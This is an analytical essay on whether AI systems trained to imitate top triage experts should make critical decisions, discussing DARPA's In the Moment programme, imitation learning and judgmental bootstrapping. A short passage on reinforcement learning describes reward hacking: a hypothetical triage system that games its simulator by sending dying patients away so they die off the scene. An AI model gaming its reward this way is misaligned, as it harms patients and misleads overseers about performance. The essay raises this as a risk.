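# Delegating critical decisions to AI systems trained to imitate top human experts

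## The decision, the expert and the argument for delegation

A few people make certain life-and-death decisions much better than most of their qualified colleagues, but there are never enough of them. One proposal is to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on their past decisions and let it decide where they cannot be present. The idea has been raised in medicine, disaster relief and military command. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up a version of it in its In the Moment programme, announced in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Whether it is a good idea depends on psychology, machine learning, and questions of law and ethics that neither field can settle.

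Triage after a bombing shows the attraction of delegation most plainly. *The development and features of the Spanish prehospital advanced triage method (META)* repeats the World Health Organization's definition of a mass-casualty incident as an event that produces more patients at one time than local resources can manage by routine procedures. Triage means sorting those patients by severity and prognosis to decide who gets treatment and evacuation first. After an attack on a crowded public place, an excellent triage officer might look at each casualty for a few seconds, put a coloured band on their wrist and move on. She can work at only one site at a time, but a system trained on her past decisions could run at a thousand sites at once, on the phones of whoever has reached the wounded.

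Even at her own site she cannot get to everyone in time. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at a British training ground in which teams of ten police officers, firefighters or ambulance staff took five to eight minutes to sort 37 simulated casualties and give the most urgent first aid. That averages about ten seconds a casualty, as the tool's name suggests, but with ten people working at once. One person alone would need something like an hour. Casualties who need bleeding stopped or an airway opened are unlikely to survive without help in the first few minutes.

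Whom to treat first is therefore a critical decision, meaning one whose errors kill people or do comparable harm and are hard to reverse. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* describes two ways it can go wrong. Over-triage gives scarce treatment to people who could have waited, at the expense of those who could not. Under-triage delays care until the patient is past saving. How reversible a wrong band is depends on how soon it is caught. In two of the runs in the British drill, ambulance crews sorted the casualties again with a slower tool that relies on measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. A second round like that can rescue a badly sorted casualty if he is still alive when the crew reaches him.

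### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's decision take effect without a person making it again. It comes in degrees, and engineers have been drawing up scales of them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea work. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user keeps, from operator down to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. Designers can limit a superb triage system to suggestions or let a poor one run alone. Four degrees are enough for the triage case.

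The mildest form of delegation is advice. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026 with drones and robot dogs that search for casualties, estimate their vital signs and put colour-coded pins on the medics' tablets. The medics still decide whom to treat or evacuate. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), medics working with the robots found every casualty, while medics without such help found about half. That is a large gain in finding casualties, which is a different skill from ranking them. The team steered the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run.

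With approval, the system makes the decision and a person has to confirm it before anything happens. Utah has tried this on a more routine decision, whether to renew a prescription, using software from Doctronic. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor as too complicated. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

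With a veto, the system's decision goes ahead unless a person cancels it. The system might send an evacuation order to an ambulance crew and give the triage officer twenty seconds to cancel it. Approval and veto can use the same screen and the same two parties, and on a quiet day they would look alike. The difference shows when the officer is busy with someone's airway, because the ambulance leaves without her response under a veto, whereas the casualty would have to wait for her if her approval were required.

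At the far end, no person takes part in the individual decision, as in Utah's plan for renewing prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software renews that class by itself but still passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The plan covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. State and federal law do not technically allow software to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Most repeat prescriptions are far from critical decisions, which is presumably part of why Utah was willing to start with them.

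### Three ways to train the system

The proposal is to use imitation learning, which trains a system to choose what a demonstrator chose in the recorded situations. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general mathematics, which is simple enough to work through using the example of the triage officer.

First, suppose she wears a camera while working many incidents. For each casualty, someone writes down the situation *s*: whether the person is walking, talking, breathing or bleeding, how many medics are free, and how far away the next ambulance is. They also write down her choice *a*, the colour of the band. The result is a long list of pairs (*s*₁, *a*₁), (*s*₂, *a*₂) and so on.

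Engineers then fit a model to the list. The model contains adjustable numbers, written θ, and turns any situation into a predicted choice π_θ(*s*). Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions differ from her real choices as little as possible:

θ* = arg min_θ Σᵢ ℓ(*a*ᵢ, π_θ(*s*ᵢ))

Here ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch on one casualty, and the sum runs over the whole list. The engineers can set larger penalties for some mismatches than for others, for example for "can wait" where the officer chose "immediate".

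Finally, for a casualty the officer never saw, the model estimates the probability that she would assign each colour, P(*a* | *s*), and picks the most probable one. This method is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. We call the resulting system the copy because it is meant to stand in for the officer.

This procedure does not measure whether the casualty lived. Gavenski and colleagues call the demonstrator a "teacher" and note that the teacher need not be an expert. A model that faithfully reproduces a mediocre officer's mistakes gets a perfect score on the measure it was trained on.

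Outcome training teaches a model to predict what happened afterwards instead of the officer's choices. *Machine learning to improve predictive performance of prehospital early warning scores*, for example, describes a model that scores ambulance patients' risk using death within seven days as the outcome. The researchers concede that seven days is a long time after the ambulance journey, and that factors other than the vital signs measured in the ambulance affect who dies. In triage, the records also cannot show what would have happened to a patient who waited if he had gone first. Nor is a risk score enough to decide who should go first, because the patient most likely to die is sometimes the one whom treatment can no longer help.

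In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. The reward may be a fixed score, or it may come from a second model that has learned to predict what people would approve of. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) recommend the second approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They argue that following human demonstrations typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance, but that learning from reward can. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played, which no human would have recommended, and which turned the game. They also warn that a system can collect reward by exploiting a flaw in its simulator. A triage system would have to practise in a simulator, because nobody would let it experiment on wounded people. If that simulator counted only deaths at the scene, the system could raise its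 score by sending hopeless cases away in ambulances before they died.

Today's leading language models combine these methods. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, then to imitate worked examples by skilled people. After that, developers reward the models for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, so few of these models are pure imitators. Roboticists have long used the same sequence. Gavenski and colleagues mention researchers who recorded themselves flying a drone, trained it to imitate their flying, and then used reinforcement learning so that it could cope with how the landscape changed in other seasons. Anyone offering a hospital "a system trained on our best triage officers" should have to say what further training the system received, because evidence about pure imitators may not apply to a system that reward training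 has made less like the people it first imitated.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument for letting a copy make critical decisions has seven premises, and how strong each one looks depends on what would happen without the copy. The alternative is usually an average responder, an exhausted one, or nobody. It is seldom the excellent officer herself, because nobody would need a copy of her if she were there.

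Sometimes almost no expert is available to make a critical decision. A suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena in May 2017. According to the BBC's *Manchester Arena Inquiry*, only one paramedic worked in the foyer where the bomb went off in the first 40 minutes after the explosion, and that paramedic arrived after 18 minutes. Twelve police officers carrying first-aid supplies had run in within ten minutes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, as concluding that there should have been more paramedics in the room to triage. People were there to help, but almost no one was qualified to decide whom to treat first, which makes this about as strong a case for an AI copy of an expert as real events are likely to provide.

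1. *Some people make the decision better than others, and it is possible to pick them out.* In a study at a Norwegian trauma centre, *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, 61.8% of patients with major trauma failed to get a trauma team when no anaesthetist had attended them before hospital, against 9.4% when one had. The anaesthetists may have gone to different sorts of accident, so part of the gap may belong to the patients. But a gap much smaller than this would still leave plenty to gain for casualties who get the average responder. It is worth noticing that after the centre changed its protocol the 61.8% fell to 36.4%, with no copying of anybody.

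2. *Training on their decisions gives a system that decides as well as they do.* Delegation could save lives on a weaker claim, that the copy beats whoever is actually there. Ordinary triage leaves room for that. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, estimated that staff at 21 American hospitals mis-sorted about a third of 5.3 million emergency visits, and that the sorting picked out only 66% of critically ill patients. In the British drill, responders using the ten-second flowchart put about 80% of casualties in the right category. The police teams managed 73% and 78% after half an hour's training. A copy therefore has to beat a constable with a flowchart, who is a cheaper and sturdier rival than the phrase "average human" suggests.

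3. *It goes on deciding as well in the situations it will meet.* The next attack will differ from the recorded ones. An average responder will be on strange ground too, since few people have sorted bomb victims outside a drill. What matters is whose judgement gets worse faster, and the officer's record on familiar cases says little about that.

4. *Running it in many places at once brings the benefit without new harm.* A thousand average officers make a great many mistakes between them, but largely different ones, while a thousand instances of one system would tend to go wrong together. Comparing the copy with a human one casualty at a time misses this entirely.

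5. *People can notice and correct its errors.* Nobody was on hand to check the lone paramedic in Manchester either, so the human standard here can be very low. Elsewhere it is higher, with a team leader and a second round of triage. The awkward part is that a copy is most useful where staff are scarcest, and those are the places with nobody free to watch it.

6. *Nothing that matters is lost when no person decides.* A bereaved family may want someone who can answer for the choice, and some people hold that only a human being should rank other human beings for rescue. Where no medic comes, there is no human decision to lose. Where a tired medic is standing in the room, there is one, and handing it over needs a justification beyond the medic's tiredness.

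7. *A system that imitates people will not pursue harmful ends of its own.* The human alternative has private motives and prejudices as well. Sax and colleagues found that mis-sorting varied with patients' social and demographic characteristics, although a bias of that kind is not the same thing as an aim. One paramedic's bad motives also reach no further than one site. And because the premise is about imitators, it gives less comfort about a system that has had a lot of training by reward.

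How much the argument relies on each of these depends on the degree of delegation. If the copy only advises a person who makes the decision, the worries about correction and about the missing human decision-maker mostly reduce to whether that person really exercises judgement. If no person is involved, all seven must hold almost fully.

The choice of comparison can also mislead in the copy's favour, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expert sorts 95% of casualties correctly, an average responder 80% and the copy 75%. Suppose also that the expert is present at 5% of sites, an average responder at 65% and nobody at 30%, where the score is zero. People alone then get 0.05 × 95 + 0.65 × 80, or about 57%, right across all sites. Putting the copy in charge everywhere raises that to 75%, but the whole improvement comes from the sites with no responder, and results get worse everywhere else.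 Using the copy only at the sites with no responder would give about 79%. Even that figure overstates the copy's benefit, because a correct ranking helps only if someone at the site can act on it, for example by applying a tourniquet.

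## Who counts as a top expert

An ambulance service that wants an AI system to imitate its best triage officer first has to identify that officer. It could compare officers by their patients' outcomes, check how often their decisions match those of other experienced officers, or ask colleagues whom they would want in charge. The best officer by one of these measures is often not the best by another.

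### Outcomes, agreement and reputation

Outcomes come closest to what the argument for delegation needs, because the purpose of the copy is to save people, but they are hard to interpret. Patients differ, as they may have done at the Norwegian trauma centre, and an officer who happens to get easier casualties will look more skilled than she is. Where incidents are rare, luck is probably a bigger problem. If a hundred officers all sort 80% of casualties correctly, and each works at one incident with 37 casualties, the number in the British drill, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of them will get 35 or more right. Her record would show an accuracy of about 95%, but a system trained to imitate her would be a copy of an officer who is right 80% of the time.

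Agreement with other experts is quicker to measure because nobody has to wait for patient outcomes. Utah's prescription pilot used this measure when doctors reviewed the software's recommendations. But it cannot be used to identify an expert who is better than her peers, because every case where she is right and they are wrong counts against her. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths among the mothers fell from about 10% to 1 or 2%. Most leading physicians still rejected his explanation, so a panel of his peers would not have chosen him as the obstetrician to copy.

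Reputation is easy to measure and has some value, since colleagues notice things that records leave out, such as who stays calm. But confidence and rank also affect reputation. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades, and those most in demand with the news media did worse than their lesser-known colleagues.

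### When experience becomes skill

All of this assumes that there is a skill to find. Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying the good intuitions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition, and found they disagreed much less than they had expected.

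Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person can see predict what happens next, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Nurses on a ward for premature babies can meet both conditions, and some of them spot an infection before the blood test shows it. People who pick stocks or predict politics years ahead have no such regularity to learn, so decades of work can make them more confident without making them much more accurate. Kahneman and Klein warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is sound.

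Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Similarly, a triage officer who judges a casualty to be past saving sends the medics elsewhere. When the casualty dies, she will probably think she was right, even if treatment might have saved the casualty.

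Rare crises seem to meet both conditions poorly. In October 2017 a gunman fired into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, and a single nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) use that night as their example of a decision made with great uncertainty, little experience of the exact problem and no good guidance. They argue that such decisions break the assumptions of theories like Klein's, in which an expert recognises a familiar pattern. Hardly any of the staff would face such a night again, and no one could tell them afterwards whether treating patients in a different order would have saved more people.

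But Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and this could apply to a triage officer. Judging how badly one person is hurt is probably a real skill, since a trauma surgeon in a violent city sees gunshot wounds every week and learns within minutes whether the bleeding was as bad as it looked. Dividing eight medics among 200 people may not be a skill, or at least not one that anybody has had enough practice to acquire. Drills provide some practice, but their organisers decide the right answers beforehand, so a high score partly measures agreement with the organisers. The first premise could therefore hold for assessing casualties but not for running the scene. A system trained to imitate everything one officer did that day would copy her guesses as closely as her skilled judgments.

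### When experts differ in values

Top experts can differ in their values as well as their skill. Suppose a surgical team can operate on one critically wounded casualty, who will die without surgery and has a 60% chance of surviving with it. In the same time, the team could treat three others and raise each one's chance of survival from 70% to 95%. Treating the three saves 0.75 lives on average, while treating the one saves 0.6. Two surgeons could accept these figures and still disagree, because one wants to save as many people as possible and the other thinks the team should treat the person in the greatest danger. Patient records could show whether the 60% estimate is right, but not which surgeon an AI should imitate.

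Researchers who test language models on triage immediately face disagreement over which decisions are right. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, chose triage as a test case while noting that no single gold standard exists for the preferences involved. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) starts from this disagreement. It presents triage dilemmas in which each possible answer is labeled as expressing a high or low level of some attribute of the decision-maker. The attributes came partly from interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six of them: following protocol, fairness, aversion to risk, continuing care for a patient once started, moral desert, and utilitarianism.

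Moral desert means considering whether a patient deserves help, for example by treating the victim of an attack before the attacker. Experts may well disagree about this, but their disagreement does not by itself mean that a system should be free to take either side, because the law has already settled some differences between experts. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. A system trained to imitate a much-admired medic could reproduce a preference that she was not legally entitled to act on.

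### The In the Moment programme

DARPA has spent more effort than anyone on copying experts who disagree. *In the Moment (ITM)* (DARPA, 2022), the call for proposals that opened the programme, asks for algorithms that can take over decisions with no human involved in "difficult domains" such as combat triage, where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. Engineers normally certify a system by counting how often it gets the right answer, so DARPA needed another reason to rely on these algorithms. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. It looks for the basis of that trust in human characteristics such as risk tolerance, rule following and values, rather than in the error rates AI researchers usually examine.

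The call describes two long-term uses. In one, soldiers with little medical training get triage decisions from a system modelled on a carefully chosen group of experienced people. That group's way of deciding would become the standard for the entire force. In the other, the commander of a field hospital tunes a system to decide as she would before letting it run on its own, since she would probably be held responsible for what it does.

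In its call, DARPA selected experts by reputation. It expected a reference pool of perhaps three to five people whom others already trust with critical decisions, and it did not require them to agree. In the first phase, an algorithm had to match the largest cluster within the pool's range of attributes, which in a pool of five might be two or three people.

#### From a medic's choices to a score

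In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe how the programme measures a person's "key decision-maker attributes", the stable traits that shape what someone does when there is no correct answer. One is the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives. A medic who gives this high priority will treat several moderately wounded people before one severely wounded person if that raises the number of survivors. Another is the priority she gives to quality of life, which favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

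The medic answers a series of short dilemmas, each with a few possible actions, and each answer gets a score for how strongly it expresses the attribute. Software then places a small smooth curve over each score and adds the curves together to form a probability distribution, which is high where her scores cluster and low where they are rare. An average would lose much of this information, since a medic who always compromises and one who swings between extremes can have the same average. In an early internal test, single-number targets compressed nearly all the alignment scores to between 0.3 and 0.5, even for systems that the researchers had built to match perfectly.

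A system answers the same dilemmas and gets a curve of its own. To compare the two curves, Cohn and colleagues use a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It blends the two curves into a third one halfway between them, measures how badly the blend would predict each party's choices, and averages the two results. With *P* for the medic's distribution, *Q* for the system's and *M* for the blend, ½(*P* + *Q*), the formula is

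JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible answers and that 80% of the time the medic chooses the one that saves more lives. A system that chooses it 70% of the time is about 0.01 away from her, and one that chooses it 20% of the time is about 0.28 away. The programme's alignment score is reversed, so 1 means full alignment.

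The measure compares how often the medic and the system choose each option overall. If the medic takes the life-saving option in one half of the dilemmas and the system takes it in the other half, the divergence is zero even though they disagree on every dilemma.

The systems in these experiments are copies only in a loose sense. A partner team used prompts and examples to push a language model towards the high or low end of an attribute. It also built a system that looks up earlier triage decisions by people with a given profile. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a software company working on the programme, describes another method, in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attributes and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target. None of these methods learns an officer's decisions one by one, as behaviour cloning does. Instead,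 they represent her by scores on a few attributes. The scores record what she cares about but not her ability to spot a casualty who is about to collapse, which has to come from the language model or from somewhere else.

#### The experiments

Cohn and colleagues report three studies from a single year. In the first, they tested whether the attributes existed in any measurable form. Ten people, some of them medical professionals, worked through three written scenarios. Experts scored the 28 responses on willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and concern for the military mission. The responses fell into clusters, which suggests that people have distinguishable styles of triage, but a sample of ten is too small to show much more.

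The second study tested whether people trust decision-makers whose style matches their own. The 32 participants were military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and civilian paramedics, who answered dilemmas on a screen and in virtual reality. They then saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without knowing which were AI systems, and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they were to delegate to it. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either saving lives or quality of life. The researchers thought they had used too few dilemmas, about 12 for each attribute, when they estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. They also thought the scenarios were too unclear for people to apply their usual strategies.

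The third study cut the scenarios to six dilemmas, displayed an injury-severity score for each casualty, and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had turned down. This time, participants were more willing to trust and delegate to a system that matched them on saving the most lives. The link remained weak or inconsistent for quality of life. The severity scores may have contributed to this, since they are a much better guide to who is likely to survive than to how well a survivor will live.

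The researchers then changed how they measured the attributes. They estimated where each person stood by comparing that person's answers with those of a larger group who had answered both simple trade-offs and realistic dilemmas. When they rescored the third study with this method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The result is encouraging, but it needs to be tested with new participants, because the researchers developed the method after seeing the old one fail for quality of life and tried it on the same data.

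A later experiment used new participants but tested different attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The attributes were how much weight a medic gives to a patient's own responsibility for what happened, to membership of the medic's unit, to the medic's personal safety, and to searching for further casualties over staying with the present one. Each participant saw decisions by a system set to match them, by one set to differ from them, and by a baseline system with no setting. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. The general finding is the title of a paper published in October 2025, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation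 to AI Systems*.

The trust ratings are less impressive than the choices. In the same experiment, the correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA's goals, set on a related statistic, were 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second. A weak correlation is compatible with an 85% preference because someone who likes one system only slightly better will still pick it when they have to choose. The rival was also weak, a baseline with its settings switched off, so the result does not show that medics would choose the matched system over an experienced colleague.

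Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, has since tried the same methods in trials with DARPA, held in Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Medics judged an unnamed "medic" and learned only after the exercise that it was an AI system. Dstl was still analysing the results when it published its account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, in March 2026.

#### The second phase

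The original plan for the second phase was mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, the phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, where defenders must trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For instance, shutting down a hospital's infected server protects patients' records but keeps doctors from reading them. Real experts may be somewhat easier to find in cybersecurity than in responding to bombings, because attacks on networks happen every day and defenders get more practice. Their feedback is still incomplete, since they can't learn from intrusions that nobody notices.

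Kitware describes the aim of this phase as delegation in high-stakes domains with no human involved, and as balancing several attributes that may conflict. The target for how often people should prefer an aligned system to a baseline rose from 60% to 85%. According to a footnote in the 2022 call, research on the performance of triage nurses motivated these goals. The footnote cites studies of how accurately nurses triage. These studies are an odd basis for the goals, because accuracy requires a right answer, which the programme says its decisions lack. An 85% preference rate also doesn't measure how many patients the system sorted well.

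### Deciding alike and deciding well

The experiments show, with some inconsistencies, that people delegate decisions more readily to a system that decides as they would, but not that those decisions are good. A medic with poor judgement will presumably find a system that makes the same poor decisions sensible.

Smith and colleagues come close to demonstrating this, although they were studying something else. They recruited 263 people online, none with medical or triage training. The participants made choices in text scenarios, then saw a synthetic decision-maker handle similar cases, sometimes choosing as they had and sometimes choosing the opposite. When it chose as they had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great, even though agreement with untrained people is no evidence of competence.

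Trust is a flawed test of a top expert if colleagues admire an officer partly because she decides as they do. Asking them whom to copy, or whether the finished copy is any good, then becomes another way of measuring agreement. A better check would separate skill from values. A physiology simulator, such as the one Kitware used to generate patients, could in principle estimate how many of those patients would survive under each system's decisions. That would expose a system that shares a medic's priorities but misjudges who is dying. It would not show whether those priorities were right, and it is odd to consult only medics about that. Potential patients have at least as much at stake, but none of these studies asked them whose priorities the system should follow.

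Ethicists objected to the programme as soon as it became public. In March 2022 the philosopher Peter Asaro told the *Washington Post* that somebody would have to decide, for example, whether civilians hurt in an explosion should get lower priority, and that a machine would not work this out. Sally Applin, an anthropologist who studies the ethics of AI, worried about the precedent of letting a machine make the decision about someone's life. She also warned of bias, since healthcare algorithms had already favoured white patients over black ones.

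The programme more or less agrees with Asaro's point. In its call, DARPA accepts that developers of self-driving cars may reasonably fix the values in advance, since the rules of the road hardly change. It argues that this does not suit military missions, where the rules of engagement and the commander's intent vary and can change quickly. The alignment method is meant to let the people in charge set the values. The call also devotes one of its four strands of work to policy, law and ethics. In DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), the programme's ethical, legal and societal advisers and its engineers discuss whether a system should reflect a trustworthy person's morals.

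Bias is a harder problem for the programme, because a system that closely matches a person will also match that person's prejudices. Cohn and colleagues concede that a system tuned to someone with a strong concern for quality of life could move severely disabled patients down the queue. They propose that such systems should add to standard medical doctrine and never override it. This seems right, but it narrows the proposal, because the expert's values would matter only where doctrine gives no guidance. Nobody in the programme has reported how often that happens.

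Applin objects to a machine making the decision at all, so no degree of alignment answers her worry about precedent. The programme's own participants do not seem to have settled whether a machine should make the decision. Kitware describes the second phase as delegation with no human involved, but its *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) says that a human must always be able to override the system in high-stakes settings.

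## When a copy decides better than the expert

The second premise in the argument for delegation is that a system trained on an expert's decisions will decide as well as she does. In some conditions it decides better, even though it learned only from her answers, because she does not always give the same answer to the same question. A triage officer might give a casualty a red band at noon but a yellow one at midnight for the same wounds. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise". It occurs within one person from day to day, and between people who judge the same case.

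Suppose the right band for one type of casualty is red, and the officer chooses red 80% of the time. A copy that always picks her most probable choice will pick red every time, so it will always be right. But if the right band is yellow and she still chooses red 80% of the time, the copy will always be wrong, while she will be right in one case in five. The copy therefore does better than the officer only when her usual choice is right, which should be the much more common situation with a real expert.

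### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

The classic demonstration used very simple copies. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed judgements by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety). Goldberg could check these ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses.

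For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that most closely reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then used the weighted sum to rate the patients in the psychologist's place. Replacing a judge with a statistical model fitted to that judge's past judgements is called judgmental bootstrapping.

Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the other patients, it was still more accurate than its psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

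#### The lens-model equation

Where the gain comes from is clearer from the lens-model equation, which builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who sees the world through a set of cues, as if through a lens:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
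- *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgements. It would be 1 if she applied fixed weights without ever lapsing.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how good her weights are.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she picks up something real that no weighted sum of these cues can capture.

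The model applies her weights with perfect consistency, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second term becomes 0, and the model's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, which gives an accuracy of 0.31.

The psychologist's own *R*ₛ was 0.77, which cuts the first term to about 0.24. Her *C* of 0.08 adds a little under 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that the psychologists scored. Inconsistency therefore lowered her score by about 0.07, and whatever she noticed beyond the weighted sum raised it by less than that. Some of the inconsistency may not be noise, because *R*ₛ also falls if a judge consistently follows a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to capture.

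#### The best psychologists and the whole group

The average gain of 0.03 is small compared with the differences between the psychologists, whose accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. A model of the typical psychologist was still much less accurate than the best psychologist, so bootstrapping does not make up for copying a weaker expert.

The best model, which scored 0.43, imitated the psychologist who ranked third, with a score of 0.36. The model of the top-ranked psychologist scored about 0.42. The third-ranked psychologist apparently had slightly better weights but applied them less consistently. An ambulance service that chooses its most accurate officer to imitate may therefore miss the one whose model would be most accurate, though the difference between these two models was very small.

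Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average scored 0.35, and a model of the average scored 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost some of what the group had noticed that a weighted sum couldn't capture. If 29 psychologists could rate every patient, using their average would be better than modeling it, but building the model requires them to rate only one set of patients.

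#### Random weights

The experts' weights may matter less than their consistency. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes how he and a colleague gave the 11 questionnaire scores random weights, keeping only the direction of each score (whether a high value points towards psychosis or away from it). These models averaged 0.30, almost the same as the psychologists' models, and a model with equal weights scored 0.34. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020), Yu and Kuncel found something similar in hiring. In three datasets covering 847 people, random weights reliably outperformed expert judgement as long as they stayed the same for every candidate.

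Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, so a checklist that weights every cue equally might do as well as a copy of the expert. But the psychologists received their cues as numbers. At a bombing, much of the officer's skill lies in seeing that a casualty's breathing is wrong, and no set of weights can do that. A modern network trained on video of the officer at work might learn some of this skill.

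### The size of the gain elsewhere

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting hail to diagnosing heart disease. Models were more accurate than the people they imitated on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The results varied widely. One model did worse by 0.19 than five students who estimated people's IQ from inkblot test results, and another did better by 0.73 than eight students who interviewed people and predicted their scores on an attitude scale. These extremes are probably unreliable because each came from so few students.

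The gain also depended on what researchers checked the judgements against. It averaged 0.08 for an objective fact such as sales or survival, 0.07 for a test score, and 0.03 for another person's opinion, though the last figure comes from only four tasks.

The most important question for delegation is how much experts gain, and the evidence on it is weak. The average gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) includes zero. For medical experts the gain was 0.01. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar distortions in a slightly smaller set of tasks, the overall gain rose to 0.23, the medical gain rose to 0.35, and experts gained more than novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer the corrected figures, but the estimate changes so much with the statistical treatment that it gives a hospital little idea of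 what it would gain from copying its best doctors.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is a larger analysis, covering 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The models averaged 0.64 and the people 0.55, but the models were tested on the same cases used to build them, which somewhat inflates their score. Their advantage was larger when people were inconsistent and smaller when people were experts. It was also smaller when people had to find the cues themselves, probably because they used information that the researchers had not recorded.

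A triage officer finds her own cues. She notices that a man who was shouting has gone quiet, and the copy cannot use that cue if nobody records it. Bootstrapping has the least to offer in this situation. The copy still has an advantage, because she may be in the fourteenth hour of her shift and fatigue does not affect the copy.

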